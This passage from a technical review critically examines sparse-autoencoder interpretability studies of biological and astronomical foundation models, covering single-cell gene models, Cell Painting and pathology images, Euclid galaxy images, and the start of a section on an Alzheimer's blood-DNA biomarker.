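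The median was 2.36, and 30 of the 50 features scored above 2. These features therefore affect Geneformer's predictions, mostly for the expected genes. However, much of this pattern follows from how the features were annotated. A feature is labeled by the genes on which it fires, so removing it directly changes the activations of those genes and affects other genes only through later layers. The result is no evidence of whether one gene regulates another.

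The ratio is also unstable when the change for other genes is close to zero. The highest ratio, 114.5, belongs to a feature that changed its own genes by 0.208 and the others by 0.002. A cell-division feature changed its own genes by 2.799, more than ten times as much, but its ratio was only 7.6 because it changed the others by 0.367.

For scGPT, the median specificity was 0.98, so removing a feature affected its own genes no more than other genes. But the test was flawed because Kendiukhov had not saved the cells' expression values and gave every gene a value of 1.0 instead. scGPT therefore received cells in which every gene was equally active, unlike any cell in its training data. The result is not evidence that scGPT's features lack specific effects, and the test needs repeating with the real values.

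### "Invisible to SVD" and 70-fold compression

Kendiukhov presents two figures as evidence of massive superposition in Geneformer. One is that 99.8% of the features are "invisible to SVD". Singular value decomposition (SVD) is closely related to PCA and ranks its axes by how much variation they capture. A feature counted as visible if the cosine between its direction and one of the top 50 axes was above 0.7, and 189 of the 82,525 features met this threshold.

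Geneformer's activations have 1,152 dimensions, so a comparison with the top 50 axes leaves out 1,102. The comparison also counts a feature as visible only if it lines up with a single axis. A feature that is an equal mix of three of the top 50 has a cosine of 0.58 with each, so it counts as invisible even though those 50 axes capture it completely.

Almost any SAE of this size would get a similar result. If 4,608 directions are spread evenly over 1,152 dimensions, their squared cosines with any one axis add up to 4,608/1,152, or 4. A visible feature contributes at least 0.49 to that total, so at most eight features can be visible on one axis and at most 400 on all 50 axes. More than 91% of the features would therefore be invisible whatever Geneformer had learned. Kendiukhov calls these features "novel", which here means only that they don't line up with an SVD axis, and many of them match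 well-known pathways.

The top 50 SVD axes also explain less variance than the SAEs (31–38% compared with 77–85%). That comparison depends on the cut-off too, since all 1,152 axes together would explain 100%.

The other figure is that Geneformer packs at least 82,525 concepts into 1,152 dimensions, a compression of more than 70 to 1. But the 82,525 features come from 18 layers, and each layer has its own activation of 1,152 numbers. The correct ratio is

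$$\frac{82{,}525}{18 \times 1{,}152} = 3.98$$

Kendiukhov set the dictionary size to four times the number of dimensions, so this ratio shows only that almost all the features fire at least sometimes. An SAE with eight times as many features as dimensions might have given a ratio close to 8. The total also counts a concept once for each layer it appears in. Geneformer may well use superposition, but neither the ratio nor the total measures how much.

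### Features without an annotation

Nearly half of the Geneformer features have no annotation. For discovery these are the most interesting ones, provided they are more than noise.

Kendiukhov looked for structure among the unannotated features in two ways. The first grouped them by their top genes, and only 2–3% formed clusters of their own. Some of these clusters contained well-known genes for ribosomal proteins or for assembling mitochondrial complexes, so an unannotated feature need not represent new biology. The second checked which features fire together, and 95% to 98.5% of the unannotated features belonged to a group that also contained annotated ones. But as Kendiukhov acknowledges, almost any unannotated feature would do so, because each layer has only 6 to 12 such groups and together they cover at least 96% of all features.

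Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, measured how much each of 4,065 features at layer 5 influences later layers by setting it to zero and counting how many features in three later layers changed consistently across 20 cells. Of the 20 features with the most such effects, 8 had no annotation. We would expect about 9 by chance, since 46% of all the features tested had no annotation, although Kendiukhov calls the result striking.

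Many of the 1.39 million effects may also be due to chance. With 20 cells, an effect with no consistent direction would pass the size threshold about 4% of the time if the changes were normally distributed. That would give roughly 500 false effects per feature, although a second filter for consistent direction would remove some. The top 20 features have 1,327 to 2,138 effects each, well above 500, but the median feature has only 284.

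The study supports a warning against studying only annotated features, a choice that Kendiukhov's follow-up shows can inflate results. When the source features were the best-annotated, 52.4% of the effects linked features that shared a database term. With randomly chosen source features, the share was 21.5% in one sample and 26.3% in another, compared with about 8.5% by chance.

An influential feature can also reflect how the cells were measured. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* found both technical and biological signals in the features of scGPT, scFoundation and Geneformer. A feature that tracks sequencing depth could affect thousands of other features and match no pathway. Comparing each unannotated feature's activation with the number of genes detected in each cell would be an easy way to filter out such features before a biologist reviews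 the rest.

Some features match no annotation because the databases are incomplete. In *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025) applied SAEs to whole-cell activations from scGPT and from scVI, an older kind of model. Of the genes they used, 270 of 1,200 for scGPT and 5,113 of 8,000 for scVI did not belong to any biological process in the Gene Ontology. A feature driven by such genes cannot match a process, even if it reflects real biology.

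They also chose each feature's genes differently. They took a cell in which the feature fires and the most similar cell in which it doesn't, then copied the expression values from the second cell into the first, one gene at a time. The genes whose replacement weakened the feature most drive it, whereas a list of genes that are merely more active in those cells would include some that don't affect the feature. This method identifies causes within the model, which may differ from causes in a living cell.

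An immunologist then examined 20 random features from each SAE and 20 random neurons from each model without knowing which were which. The features were easier to interpret than the neurons, but for nearly half of the features, neither the expert nor the enrichment test found an interpretation. The expert's interpretations were sometimes more specific than the test's. For one scVI feature, the test returned "positive regulation of immune response", while the expert recognised the genes of plasmacytoid dendritic cells, a rare type of immune cell, although a few genes did not fit.

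## Cell and tissue images

A feature in a single-cell model comes with a list of gene names that an expert can recognise, but a feature in a microscopy model comes with pictures of cells, and often nobody can say what the pictures have in common. In Cell Painting, a widely used technique, researchers treat cells with a drug or switch off a gene, then stain the cells with six fluorescent dyes and photograph them. Anyone can check whether a feature responds to a fish's dorsal fin, but Hayir, Crawford and Lu (2026) note in *MorphoHELM* that a treatment can change cells in ways that are statistically reproducible yet invisible to people.

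### Batch effects

Laboratories grow the cells on plates with hundreds of small wells, one treatment per well, and photograph the plates in batches. Images from different batches differ for reasons unrelated to the treatment. *CellFlux* (2025) lists staining protocols, reagents, temperature and humidity among the causes. These differences, called batch effects, are generally larger between batches or laboratories than between wells on the same plate, according to *Integrating chemical structures as treatments improves representations of microscopy images* (2025).

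Batch effects can make a model look much better than it is. On RxRx1, a collection of images of cells with silenced genes, researchers first reported over 80% accuracy at matching images of the same silenced gene, but accuracy was around 40% with held-out batches. Hayir and colleagues also tested whether models can group drugs that work in the same way. Random ranking would succeed for about 5% of drugs by their measure, and every model did worse than that when comparing images from different laboratories. Matching images of the same drug was easier. For 301 compounds with strong effects, even the weakest models did about ten times better than chance in the hardest setting.

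An SAE trained on a cell-image model's activations will probably learn some features that track batches, because batch effects change every image on a plate. If a treatment appears on only a few plates, a feature that tracks those plates can look like one that tracks the treatment.

### Whitening with control cells

In *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning* (2024 preprint, published at ICML 2025), Donhauser, Ulicna and colleagues tried to reduce this problem before learning any features. Their main foundation model has 1.9 billion parameters and learned to fill in hidden parts of Cell Painting images. They averaged its activations over the 1,024 patches of each image crop, which gave 1,664 numbers per crop, so each feature describes a whole crop. They took the activations from the layer where a linear probe best predicted groups of related genes, so labels influenced the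 choice of layer.

Every such experiment includes untreated control cells, and the ways in which these differ from one another can't be effects of a treatment. Donhauser and colleagues ran PCA on the control cells to find the axes $v_i$ along which they vary, and then rescaled every activation $x$ along those axes:

$$\tilde{x}_i = \frac{v_i \cdot (x - \mu)}{s_i}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average control activation and $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the controls along axis $i$. Suppose the controls have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis, because of uneven staining, and 1 along another. Suppose also that a gene knockout shifts cells by 3 along the second axis. Before this step, called whitening, staining contributes about 100 to the squared distances the SAE has to reconstruct, and the knockout contributes 9. After whitening, staining contributes 1 and the knockout still contributes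 9.

The researchers call this weak supervision because it uses knowledge of which wells were untreated. This label is easy to obtain and doesn't specify what to look for.

Whitening shrinks batch differences, but a linear probe can still detect them. It also magnifies any direction in which the controls hardly vary, even if that direction is mostly noise. This may be why Hayir and colleagues found that whitening made most of their comparisons between images worse. They were not training SAEs, though, and whitening clearly helped Donhauser and colleagues.

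### Iterative Codebook Feature Learning

Iterative Codebook Feature Learning (ICFL), the method that Donhauser and colleagues propose, keeps the decoder of a standard SAE but replaces the trained encoder with a search:

1. Find the five feature directions that best match the activation.
2. Calculate the strengths for those five that rebuild the activation most accurately.
3. Subtract the result from the activation and repeat with what is left, for 20 rounds in total.

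At most 100 of the 8,192 features are therefore active. Training then holds the strengths fixed and adjusts the directions to reduce the reconstruction error. Every 100 steps, if two directions are nearly identical, the method replaces one with a random direction.

The second step deals with the interference that affects a TopK SAE. If the directions are again (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), an activation of (2.2, 1.6) is one unit of the first plus two of the third. Measuring the activation along each direction gives 2.2, 1.6 and 2.6. An encoder that kept the two largest measurements would return strengths of 2.2 and 2.6, both too high. ICFL with two directions per round would pick the same two features but then solve for their strengths together, which gives the correct values, 1 and 2.

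The third step helps the search find fainter patterns. Once the search has subtracted the dominant directions, later rounds can choose features that those directions would otherwise have kept from being chosen. This also keeps more of the dictionary in use. With whitening, 341 of ICFL's features were dead, meaning they fired on fewer than 1 in 100,000 inputs, compared with 8,026 for a TopK SAE of the same size.

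### How much biology survives

Donhauser and colleagues trained linear probes for five tasks, first on the original activations and then on activations reconstructed from the features. In every task except batch prediction, the test images came from different experiments than the training images, so recognising a batch could not raise the score. They show the accuracies after reconstruction in a chart and describe them in the text.

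| Task | Classes | Guessing | Original activations | Rebuilt from features | Features with selectivity above 0.1 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell type | 23 | 4.3% | 97.2% | Almost unchanged | 928 | 73 |
| Experimental batch | 272 | 0.4% | 87.8% | Almost unchanged | 243 | 11 |
| Gene silenced with siRNA | 1,138 | 0.1% | 51.6% | Lower | 681 | 0 |
| Gene knocked out with CRISPR | 5 | 20% | 94.6% | Almost unchanged | 13 | 0 |
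| Functional group of the knocked-out gene | 39 | 2.6% | 32.1% | Lower | 166 | 0 |

The sparse code keeps nearly all the information about cell types, batches and the five knockouts, which the researchers chose for their strong effects. It loses a significant part of the information needed for the two harder tasks, which are the closest to discovery because undescribed effects are likely to be subtle. Allowing more active features helped a little, and whitening helped more.

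Donhauser and colleagues suggest that the subtle changes may not correspond to linear directions in the activations. That can't explain the loss in this test, because a linear probe could recover the lost information from the original activations. But it could explain why the original accuracy was only 32.1% for the gene groups.

ICFL and the TopK SAE kept similar amounts of information, but ICFL's features were more selective. Selectivity is the share of images with a label on which a feature fires, minus the share of other images on which it fires. The comparison puts TopK at a disadvantage because 8,026 of its features were dead. Only 166 were left, and since 100 had to be active at once, the average one must have fired on about 60% of inputs. Features that fire this often cannot be very specific. Better protection against dead features in the TopK SAE would have made the comparison fairer.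 The 166 features also kept about as much information as ICFL's thousands, which suggests that probes on reconstructed activations are weak evidence of whether single features have a meaning.

A selectivity of 0.1 is a weak match. If a feature fires on 12% of images from one gene group and 2% of images from the other 38, and the groups are the same size, only about 14% of the images that activate it come from that group. For the 1,138 silenced genes, some scores above 0.1 may be due to chance, since there are only about 71 images per gene. Chance is a much less likely explanation for those 166 features, since there are almost 1,500 images per gene group.

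Even after whitening, the dictionary reflected batches more strongly than gene groups. Eleven features had a selectivity above 0.5 for a batch, and none did for a gene or gene group. Anyone searching the dictionary for an unknown effect would therefore first have to check each candidate in other batches.

Donhauser and colleagues also compared ICFL with 964 measurements from CellProfiler, a program that uses hand-written rules to calculate cell size, shape and texture. ICFL's best features were almost as selective as the best of these measurements. Perturbations that were easy to distinguish with one method were mostly easy to distinguish with the other, with a correlation of 0.71. The researchers take this as a sign that both methods capture similar patterns, but it could just mean that some perturbations change cells more than others. CellProfiler is a strong baseline. In most of the settings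 Hayir and colleagues tested, it was better than every foundation model at matching images of the same treatment.

### Changes visible in the cells

To see what a feature responds to, Donhauser and colleagues compared its direction with the activation of every small patch in an image and drew the result as a heat map. Some features are easy to describe. One responds to long, spindle-shaped cells, another to tightly packed cells, and a third to small, bright cells that don't touch their neighbours.

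Other features fit the gene's known function. *ALG-3* helps attach sugars to proteins in the endoplasmic reticulum, a network of membranes inside the cell. In one image of cells without *ALG-3*, the heat map of a matching feature had a correlation of 0.63 with the dye for that network but only 0.16 with the dye for actin, the protein that forms much of the cell's skeleton. For *OPA-1*, which maintains the shape of mitochondria, the heat map highlighted regions with enlarged mitochondria, although its correlation with the mitochondrial dye was a modest 0.41.

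For two more genes, *PLK-1* and *TMED-2*, the heat maps were brightest where there were no cells, so the features seem to respond to sparse wells. A drop in cell number can be a real effect of losing a gene, but researchers can count cells without a foundation model. *Same Encoder, Different Winner* (2026) cites a finding that cell count alone predicts the biological activity of compounds substantially better than chance. Researchers could discard such features early by correlating each one with the number of cells.

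The most interesting example is a feature that fires on images of cells with a knocked-out adherens junction gene. Adherens junctions attach neighbouring cells to each other, and cells with the knockout are small and isolated. CRISPR doesn't edit every cell, so some cells in each well remain normal. In five images with 121 cells, an expert marked 31 that looked normal and still extended towards their neighbours. The feature's heat map was dark on 27 of these. The labels gave only the knocked-out gene for each well, so the feature distinguished between cells with the same label.

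This is still a small test on images that strongly activated the feature. Donhauser and colleagues report how many normal-looking cells were dark, but not how many of the other 90 were. Nobody sequenced the cells, so the evidence that the 31 had escaped editing is an expert's judgment that they looked normal.

### Matching tissue features to gene expression

Measuring molecules in the same cells gives a check that doesn't depend on how the cells look. Biologists can now do this for tissue sections stained with the dyes haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which pathologists examine under the microscope. A technique called Xenium records the positions of individual RNA molecules in the same section, for a panel of a few hundred to 5,000 genes.

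Earlier work with SAEs on pathology models relied more on people. *Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders* linked features to counts of particular cells. The PICASSO project, described in *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, trained an SAE on more than 120 million tissue patches from 32 cancer types, and pathologists interpreted selected features.

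Vilars, Trinh and colleagues (2026) replaced the pathologists' interpretations with RNA measurements in *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models*. Their benchmark, BioScore, covers eight pathology models and three models trained on natural images. For each model, they trained an SAE on 1.29 million H&E patches from 13 organs, without labels or gene data. At most 8.5% of the features in these SAEs were dead, so the near-total failure of TopK on Cell Painting is not typical of biological images.

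They then defined 52 cell identities by marker genes from published studies. For example, the hormone-producing islet cells of the pancreas have high levels of *CHGA*, *INS* and *SST*. They used the RNA in each patch to calculate how far an identity's markers exceeded their expected level. These values map that identity across the tissue.

The score for a match between a group of features and an identity is

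$$Q = \rho - 3U$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the group's activity and the identity's map, and $U$ is a penalty for also following other identities. Suppose a group has a correlation of 0.6 with plasma cells, whose map has a correlation of 0.5 with that of B cells. A group that followed only plasma cells should then have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 with B cells. If the real figure is 0.5, the excess is 0.2. $U$ is the root mean square of these excesses over all the other identities, with negative ones counted as zero. If B cells are the only one of 50 with an excess, $Q$ falls from 0.6 to 0.52. A group that follows immune cells in general might have the same excess for ten identities, and its $Q$ would be 0.33. BioScore takes the best group for each identity and averages the results, with weights that stop the 31 immune identities from dominating.

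The pathology models scored between 0.299 and 0.371, and the natural-image models between 0.214 and 0.232. Training on tissue therefore helped, most of all for pancreatic islet cells, where the average correlation was 0.57 for pathology models and 0.09 for natural-image models. The two kinds of model were nearly equal for T cells, and no model had a useful group for mast cells. On Cell Painting, by contrast, the natural-image model DINOv2 beat the models trained on microscope images in most of Hayir and colleagues' tests.

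### Why the number of groups is fixed

Each SAE has eight times as many features as its model's activations have dimensions, so the number of features ranges from 6,144 for CLIP to 20,480 for Virchow, the top-scoring model. BioScore keeps the best match, so an SAE with more features has more chances to score well, a concern that also applies to comparing SAEs with PCA on everyday scenes. Vilars and colleagues therefore clustered each SAE's features into 3,000 groups with similar directions, giving every model the same number of candidates.

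The grouping had little effect, since removing it changed no model's score by more than 0.008. Among models with dictionaries of 8,192 features, the pathology model UNI scored 0.356, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 scored 0.223 and 0.232. Using far fewer groups, only 50, lowered the average score over all models from 0.315 to 0.084, because each group then mixed unrelated features.

Using a fixed number of groups makes the models comparable, but a score of 0.21 is still hard to interpret. BioScore picks the best of 3,000 groups on the same patches it uses to compute the score, so part of every score may be due to chance. Choosing groups on some sections and scoring them on others would show how large that part is.

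A supervised probe did undergo that test on the 27 identities where it was possible. Its average correlation with the maps ranged from 0.33 to 0.54 across the models, compared with 0.21 to 0.37 for the best groups. As in the cell images, single features captured less information than the full activations contain. But the two methods ranked the models similarly, which supports using BioScore to compare models.

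Scores for a single identity are less reliable. When Vilars and colleagues retrained the SAE for the pathology model CHIEF with different random seeds, its score for islet cells ranged from 0.14 to 0.43. They suspect that only some runs produced a feature dedicated to islet cells.

### What a molecular measurement adds

An expert who labels an image works from the same input as the model, so the labels can include only what people can see and have learned to name. RNA counts come from a separate measurement of the same tissue and can distinguish cells that look alike. A pathologist can recognise a lymphocyte in an H&E section but usually can't tell from its appearance whether it is a T cell or a B cell. If a feature correlates with the RNA of only one of them, that is evidence that the two look different in a way people have missed, or that they tend to lie in different places.

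RNA measurements are also limited because each patch is 120 micrometres wide and contains many cells, so a feature can match an identity by responding to the surrounding tissue. Small, scattered cells are easy to miss in a patch of this size, and Vilars and colleagues suggest that this is why immune identities scored lower. *Predicting Single-Cell Spatial Gene Expression from H&E using Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) similarly found that pathology models' activations predict the gene expression of a region much better than that of a single cell.

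The reference also depends on human choices. Experts reported the marker genes, and the makers of each panel decided which genes to measure. BioScore could not include fibroblasts or liver cells because no panel contained their main markers. A pathologist also checked that the maps of the 52 identities made sense on the H&E images.

All 52 identities were already known, so BioScore tests rediscovery. With the same data, a researcher could also start from a group of features that matches no identity and list the genes with unusually high RNA levels where the group fires. If the same genes came up in tissue from other patients and laboratories, the group would have a molecular description even if nobody could identify the visual pattern it responds to.

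## Galaxy images

Astronomers sort galaxies partly by morphology, their visible shape and structure. Some are smooth ellipses, and others are discs with spiral arms or a central bar. As with tissue, the labels traditionally come from people looking at pictures. Telescopes take far more pictures than specialists can examine, so a volunteer project called Galaxy Zoo took on much of the work. According to *Environmental Dependence of Galaxy properties* (2026), hundreds of thousands of volunteers sorted nearly a million galaxies into ellipticals, spirals and mergers in the project's first round. The second round had 11 questions with 37 possible answers, and the median galaxy received 44 classifications.

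The questions form a tree, in which each answer determines the next question. The label for an answer is its vote fraction, the share of volunteers who chose it. The tree's designers do revise it, and for the Cosmic Dawn survey they added a question about bright clumps (*Galaxy Zoo*, 2025). But the votes don't record a structure that no question covers, even if many volunteers notice it.

Wu and Walmsley (2025) used SAEs to look for structure in images from Euclid, a European space telescope. Their study, *Re-envisioning Euclid Galaxy Morphology*, is a short workshop paper, and Wu (2025) calls the results preliminary in a blog post with the same title.

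### One model with labels and one without

The study compares two foundation models. One of them, Zoobot, learned to predict volunteers' answers, first for about a million galaxies from four other telescopes and then for Euclid galaxies. It computes an activation of 640 numbers for each image.

The other model is a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learned from three million Euclid images without labels. During training, Wu and Walmsley hid 90% of each image, in squares of 8 by 8 pixels, and the network learned to fill in the rest. The researchers then trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the MAE's activations, which have 384 numbers each.

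Both models were analyzed with a Matryoshka SAE that has an average of 64 active features per image. Each SAE has nested groups of 64, 64, 128 and so on up to 1,024 features, for a total of 2,048 if the sizes keep doubling. As with the Cell Painting crops, each feature describes a whole image, so it doesn't show which part of the galaxy it responds to.

### Agreement with the volunteers

Wu and Walmsley scored each feature by calculating the Spearman correlation between its strength and the vote fraction for each of the 46 possible answers, which measures how similarly the two rank the same images. They kept each feature's strongest correlation, ignoring its sign, and averaged the results over the top 5 or top 64 features. The top features are those that fire most often for the SAE and the components that capture the most variation for PCA, the baseline that Beattie and colleagues used on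 everyday scenes.

| Source model | Features averaged | PCA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoobot (volunteers' answers) | Top 5 | 0.618 | 0.402 |
| Zoobot (volunteers' answers) | Top 64 | 0.176 | 0.296 |
| MAE (no labels) | Top 5 | 0.455 | 0.589 |
| MAE (no labels) | Top 64 | 0.434 | 0.523 |

PCA does better than the SAE only for the top five Zoobot components. The first component separates smooth galaxies from those with visible features. This is also the first question in the tree, and the component has a correlation of about 0.87 with the answer. The next few components correspond to later questions, such as whether a disc is edge-on or has spiral arms. Wu and Walmsley could no longer recognise anything in the components after about the first 30, whereas many SAE features further down the list still matched an answer. Leaving out the first question lowered most of the scores slightly but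 didn't change the pattern.

The averages over 64 features somewhat exaggerate the SAE's advantage. Principal components are uncorrelated with one another, so their squared correlations with any one answer add up to at most 1 (exactly for ordinary correlations, approximately for Spearman's). If the first component has a correlation of 0.87 with "smooth", the other 63 can average at most about 0.06 with it. SAE features have no such limit, so a dictionary with 64 near-copies of a "smooth galaxy" feature would score very well despite containing only one concept. The scene experiment avoided this problem by finding the best feature for each class instead of the best class for each feature.

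Wu and Walmsley estimate that a random ranking of the images would score 0.041 in the Zoobot test and 0.0072 in the MAE test. They seem to have used base-10 logarithms in a formula that needs natural ones. Natural logarithms would give 0.062 and 0.011, but every average in the table is well above both figures. As in the scene experiment, random directions in the same activations would be a harder comparison, especially for Zoobot, which was trained to predict these answers.

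It is also unclear whether the features were matched to volunteers' votes or to Zoobot's predictions of those votes. *Euclid* (2026), a study of galaxies in clusters, reports that 9,976 volunteers classified 114,000 Euclid galaxies, but the published catalogue of 380,111 galaxies contains Zoobot's predictions of how volunteers would vote. The MAE's test set had 76,061 images, almost exactly a fifth of that catalogue, which suggests that Wu and Walmsley used the predictions. If they also used them to score Zoobot's features, the Zoobot half of the table is partly circular, because Zoobot calculates its predictions from the same activations that the SAE and PCA decompose.

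### Low agreement is not novelty

The features that match no answer are more interesting for discovery. In the last and largest group of the Zoobot SAE, the average correlation is only about 0.1. Rarity alone could explain the low scores of these thousand or so features, so the scores are not enough to make them candidates for new structure.

Suppose a feature fires on exactly the share $p$ of galaxies with the highest vote fractions for some answer, and ranks those galaxies perfectly. If no two galaxies have the same vote fraction, its Spearman correlation with the answer is

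$$r = \sqrt{1 - (1-p)^3}$$

The correlation is below 1 because the feature is zero for all the other galaxies, so it can't rank them. A perfect feature has a correlation of 0.17 if it fires on 1% of galaxies, and 0.10 if it fires on a third of a percent. A feature in the last group could therefore be an excellent detector of something rare that the volunteers had already labelled.

Wu and Walmsley also tried to predict each feature's strength from all 46 answers at once with a linear regression. They suggest that a feature the answers can't predict may be new, but point out that it may also respond to several unrelated things. It could also be a combination of known answers. For example, a weighted sum of the votes for a bar and for tightly wound arms will not exactly reproduce a feature that fires only on galaxies with both.

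Since neither score can identify something new, the case for structure outside the questionnaire rests on the pictures.

### Dust lanes, rings and blue companions

Wu and Walmsley give two examples of Zoobot features that the Euclid questions don't cover: dust lanes in edge-on discs, and elliptical galaxies with bluer companions. Wu's post adds ringed galaxies. Wu and Walmsley don't report how many of the images that activate each feature show the structure described.

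A dust lane is a dark stripe along the middle of a disc seen from the side, where dust blocks the starlight. Dust lanes are a real and well-known property of galaxies, and a stripe that follows the plane of the disc in many galaxies is unlikely to be a camera fault. Holwerda, Kelvin and colleagues (2019), in *The frequency of dust lanes in edge-on spiral galaxies*, found them in about half of the edge-on galaxies in their sample, using votes from a version of the Galaxy Zoo question tree that offered "dust lane" as an answer. Raj, in *Re‑envisioning Galaxy Morphology with Sparse Autoencoders*, a summary for the website Astrobites, lists dust lanes among features "that no one ever labeled", but this is true only of the Euclid questions.

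The older labels for dust lanes were poor, though. In Galaxy Zoo 2, volunteers could choose "dust lane" only after saying that something about the galaxy was odd, and Holwerda and colleagues report that many did not find dust lanes odd. Volunteers could also choose only one odd feature. As *Galaxy Zoo 2* (2013) points out, someone looking at a merging galaxy with a dust lane would usually choose "merger", leaving the dust lane unrecorded. An SAE feature that fires on dust lanes would not be a discovery, but it could fill such gaps.

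Rings, like dust lanes, are a known property missing from one questionnaire. Buta (2017) classified thousands of ringed galaxies from the Galaxy Zoo 2 database in *Galactic Rings Revisited. I. CVRHS Classifications of 3962 Ringed Galaxies*, and the Cosmic Dawn questionnaire includes rings in its final question about rare features.

The feature for ellipticals with bluer companions is harder to judge. It could mark small galaxies orbiting a large one, a physical relationship that astronomers have long known about, or galaxies that only happen to lie in the same direction, one far behind the other. Zooniverse, the website that hosts Galaxy Zoo, tells volunteers that two neighbouring galaxies with no sign of distortion are probably a chance alignment. The colour difference fits either explanation. Ellipticals are usually red because they form few new stars, so even an unrelated galaxy beside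 one would usually look bluer.

Another of the most frequently active Zoobot features responds to images with tidal streams, clumps or companions. Wu considers it the least coherent of the top five but finds it intriguing because all three can be signs of galaxies interacting. Interactions are also a familiar category, so at best this feature groups known signs of interaction.

### How the source model shapes the result

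Zoobot's principal components show how strongly training labels can shape a model's representations. Zoobot was trained to distinguish between answers in the Galaxy Zoo decision tree, so its activations vary most along directions that correspond to the tree's main questions. Using PCA on Zoobot to look for natural categories of galaxies would therefore mostly recover those questions.

Zoobot also represents some structure that its labels don't describe, much as BioCLIP 2 separates the sexes of a species after training on taxonomic names. Wu says that neither rings nor dust lanes were part of Zoobot's training objective. A network might still need to recognise a ring to avoid mistaking it for a tightly wound spiral arm. A structure that is irrelevant to all the questions Zoobot was trained to answer is less likely to be represented in its activations.

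The MAE is trained to fill in missing parts of images, including any faults, rather than to predict questionnaire answers. Several of its top principal components show imaging artefacts, such as cosmic rays hitting the detector. Its SAE features also fire mainly on artefacts, such as saturated stars and ghosts (false images caused by reflections inside the telescope). These artefacts are comparable to batch effects in microscopy.

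The artefacts probably also explain the MAE's surprisingly high scores in the table. The Euclid tree lets volunteers report problems with an image, and most of the answers that the MAE features match best report such problems. The scores therefore mostly show that the MAE's features detect the same faults the volunteers reported, and are weak evidence of how well the model represents galaxies. Like the paper, Raj compares the MAE's scores with Zoobot's, but Wu warns against this because the two datasets differ. Zoobot's dataset contains about 380,000 well-resolved galaxies, while the MAE's also includes stars and artefacts.

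In this study, the named examples of structure outside the questionnaire came from Zoobot, the model trained on labels, although we might expect them to come from the label-free MAE. Wu thinks the MAE is probably full of interesting features too, but says that some are hard to interpret. The study therefore shows that SAEs can find instrument effects in a self-supervised model, but not yet that they can find astrophysical structure there that a supervised model misses. A fairer test would train SAEs on both models' activations for the same set of clean galaxy images.

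Some instrument effects do not appear in the image. The astronomy model AION-1 receives both images and a map of where the survey's software detected objects. In *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, Kendiukhov (2026) moved this map by 25 pixels and left the image unchanged. AION-1's estimate of a galaxy's brightness in green light typically changed by 79%. The software failed to mark 3.7% of the targets in the survey, so an SAE trained on this model could learn a feature for "missed by the software". The galaxies that activated this feature might have nothing else in common. Zoobot and the MAE use only images, so this particular error cannot occur with them.

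### From a visual grouping to a finding

Wu and Walmsley report no follow-up observations and leave the rare objects that SAEs may find for "future targeted investigation". The observations that would help depend on the feature.

To rule out artefacts, astronomers can look at the same patch of sky in another exposure or with another telescope. A cosmic ray hit will be gone, and a ghost will usually have moved or vanished, while a real structure will still be there.

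The distances to the blue companions are missing. Astronomers estimate distance from redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light by the expansion of the universe. They can measure redshift precisely from a spectrum or estimate it more easily from images and brightness. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) found that image-based estimates from AION-1 had a typical error of 0.015, relative to one plus the redshift. Multiplied by the speed of light, this error is about 4,500 kilometres per second, whereas a companion usually moves at no more than several hundred kilometres per second relative to its host. The image-based estimates can therefore identify a galaxy far in the background, but confirming a companion requires spectra of both galaxies. Galaxy Zoo's catalogue of merging pairs guarantees a spectrum for only one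 galaxy in each pair.

Confirming every pair with spectra would only produce a list of companions. To learn something new from the feature, astronomers would have to show that these ellipticals have more blue companions than similar galaxies elsewhere, or that the companions differ in some measurable way.

Holwerda and colleagues' work on dust lanes is a good model for this step. They used volunteers' votes on 49,851 nearby galaxies with known redshifts, and estimated each galaxy's stellar mass, dust mass and star formation rate from its brightness at many wavelengths. Dust lanes began to appear in galaxies whose stars total about a billion solar masses, and were not linked to star formation rate. They relate this to a balance between gravity, which flattens the dust into a thin layer, and turbulence, which stirs it up.

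An SAE feature could replace the votes in a study like this and extend the study to many more galaxies. Infrared and submillimetre observations could check the feature independently, because dust glows at those wavelengths and is visible without starlight behind it.

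## A candidate blood marker for Alzheimer's disease

Nobody has yet tested the white wing patch on *Heliconius* butterflies or the blue companions of elliptical galaxies on new data. In January 2026, Goodfire and the AI neuroscience company Prima Mente took this step with a candidate blood marker for Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how they traced a disease classifier's predictions back to SAE features and, from what those features had in common, hypothesized that Alzheimer's disease changes the lengths of the DNA fragments in a patient's blood. They then tested the hypothesis on people from a different study.

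### DNA fragments in blood

Dying cells release DNA into the bloodstream, where enzymes cut it into short pieces called cell-free DNA. *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that this DNA has a half-life of only 15 to 30 minutes, so a blood sample shows which cells have died recently. Most of the fragments normally come from white blood cells, but damaged organs also contribute.

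Cells attach small chemical tags called methyl groups to some of the Cs in their DNA. The pattern of tags differs between cell types, so it can indicate which type of cell a DNA fragment came from.

The length of a fragment reflects how the cell had packed its DNA. About 147 base pairs wrap around a spool of proteins, and about 20 more link that spool to the next. The proteins shield the wrapped DNA from enzymes, so the most common fragment length is about 167 base pairs. If a fragment is much shorter than 147 base pairs, enzymes have usually cut into the wrapped part. Tumours tend to release shorter fragments than healthy cells do, and cancer researchers have used this difference in diagnosis for years. Fragments with little methylation are also generally shorter.

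### The Pleiades classifier

Unlike Evo 2, Prima Mente's foundation model, Pleiades, takes methylation as input as well as the four bases. The abstract of its 2025 preprint, *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*, describes three sizes of the model, the largest with 7 billion parameters, trained on 1.9 trillion tokens. Each token stands for a base or a methyl group. The model learned first to predict the next token and then to reconstruct its input.

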